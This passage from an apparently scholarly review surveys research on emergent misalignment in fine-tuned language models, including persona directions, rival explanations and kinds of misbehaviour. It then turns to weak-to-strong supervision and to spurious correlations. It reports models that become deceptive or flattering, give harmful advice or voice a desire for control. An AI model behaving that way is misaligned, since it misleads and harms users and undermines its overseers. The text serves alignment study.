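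Broad misalignment also emerged in reinforcement learning when Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer, so the researchers conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples each, reduced it to 0.1%, and the same number of steps on good health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

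*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides a stronger causal test, using a small set of persona directions identified before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model with no harmful fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Removing them from the weight gradients instead made almost no difference, so training can evidently activate the persona in other ways.

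In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for text associated with them. The search returned many stories about villains and domination, which suggests that the features came from such stories. But a search can't show that a model pretrained without them would lack the features.

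### Rival explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues' results count against this as a full explanation. They repeated the supervised experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version.

However, some general damage does occur. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) scored models' alignment from 0 to 100. One large Qwen model's score fell from 93.1 to 82.1 after fine-tuning on secure code and to 61.0 after insecure code. GPT-4o's score rose slightly from 93.2 to 95.7 after secure code and fell to 67.7 after insecure code.

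Costa and Vicente argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to portray different characters. They had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The result for secure code suggests that much of the increase after insecure code comes from fine-tuning in general.

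The broad behaviour may not be a single behaviour either. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Some models with nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways. Wang and colleagues had also found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. A shared persona can explain why misalignment spreads, but something else in the training data must influence its form.

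The evidence that the broad solution is "easy" is also less direct than Lovering and colleagues' evidence on extractability, because Soligo and colleagues compared the norms of solutions that training had already found. Zhang and colleagues came closer to predicting the result before training. From a model's activations before fine-tuning, they predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers to different questions would be after fine-tuning.

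### Weak-to-strong generalization

A preference for solutions that pretraining has made easy can also correct bad training data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those labels and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on correct ones. Their measure is

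performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the large model's accuracy with correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over half. Adding a loss that rewards confidence in the student's own predictions raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between teacher and student. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

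A student that copied its teacher perfectly would be no more accurate than the teacher. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model already represents the intended task well and finds a weaker model's mistakes hard to imitate. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes. In the terms of Marty and colleagues, the intended concept has a short description and the mistakes require a long additional one, so a student should learn the concept first and the mistakes only with more data. This is consistent with the results for teachers much weaker than their students, where the student's accuracy on the correct labels often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data.

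Fine-tuning on the flawed weak labels also improved the representation. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe fitted to correct labels scored 72% on the pretrained model and 78% on the fine-tuned one. Full fine-tuning on correct labels scored 82%. Burns and colleagues compare this finding with the results of last-layer retraining.

The teacher's mistakes may sometimes be easy to imitate. Burns and colleagues point out that models pretrained on human text may be very good at predicting human errors. If so, copying a human supervisor could be the easy solution. The student models in their experiments had also probably seen similar tasks in pretraining, which would make the intended concept unusually easy to elicit.

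### Weak teachers and spurious correlations

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* studies what happens when the data are biased as well. Its theory fits linear heads to frozen representations. The teacher's representation mixes the core feature with information about which group an example belongs to, and the student's separates them better. Let m_T be the minority group's share of the teacher's labelled data, m_S its share of the student's unlabelled data, and m its share of the test data. If unlabelled data are plentiful and the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, their errors are proportional to

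- teacher: p + M·(m − m_T)²
- student: 1 + M·(m_S − m_T)²

Here p is at least 2 and grows with the number of group-related directions in the teacher's representation, and M measures how far apart the groups are in that representation.

With p = 2, M = 20, a teacher trained with a 40% minority share, and a balanced test set, the teacher's error is 2.2. A student whose data also have a 40% minority share has an error of 1, but with a 10% share its error is 2.8, worse than the teacher's. More unlabelled data wouldn't fix this. Noise in the teacher's labelled data affects its predictions least at the group mix it trained on, much as a regression line is most precise near the average of its data. A student with a different mix therefore learns from less precise labels.

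This theory has no simplicity bias, because with unlimited labelled data even the teacher would learn the core feature perfectly. It therefore describes a different problem from the preference for easy backgrounds.

Its prediction held in experiments with frozen image models on Waterbirds and three other datasets. When the teacher had trained on biased data, students outperformed the teacher most when their own data were similarly biased, and the gain shrank as their data became more balanced. Last-layer retraining, by contrast, needs balanced data, but it uses correct labels.

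The proposed remedy needs no group labels. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, it keeps the examples the student is most confident about and retrains on them with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is now the probability the student gives the teacher's label. This loss limits the penalty for confidently disagreeing with the teacher. At p = 0.01, cross-entropy is 4.6, while this loss with q = 0.7 is about 1.4.

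Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. Worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 21% in relative terms on Waterbirds, and by 4% and 8% on two other datasets. With a biased teacher and balanced unlabelled data, the confidence filter removed a larger share of the minority examples, which moved the student's data back towards the teacher's mix. AFR does roughly the opposite by upweighting the network's mistakes, but it has correct labels.
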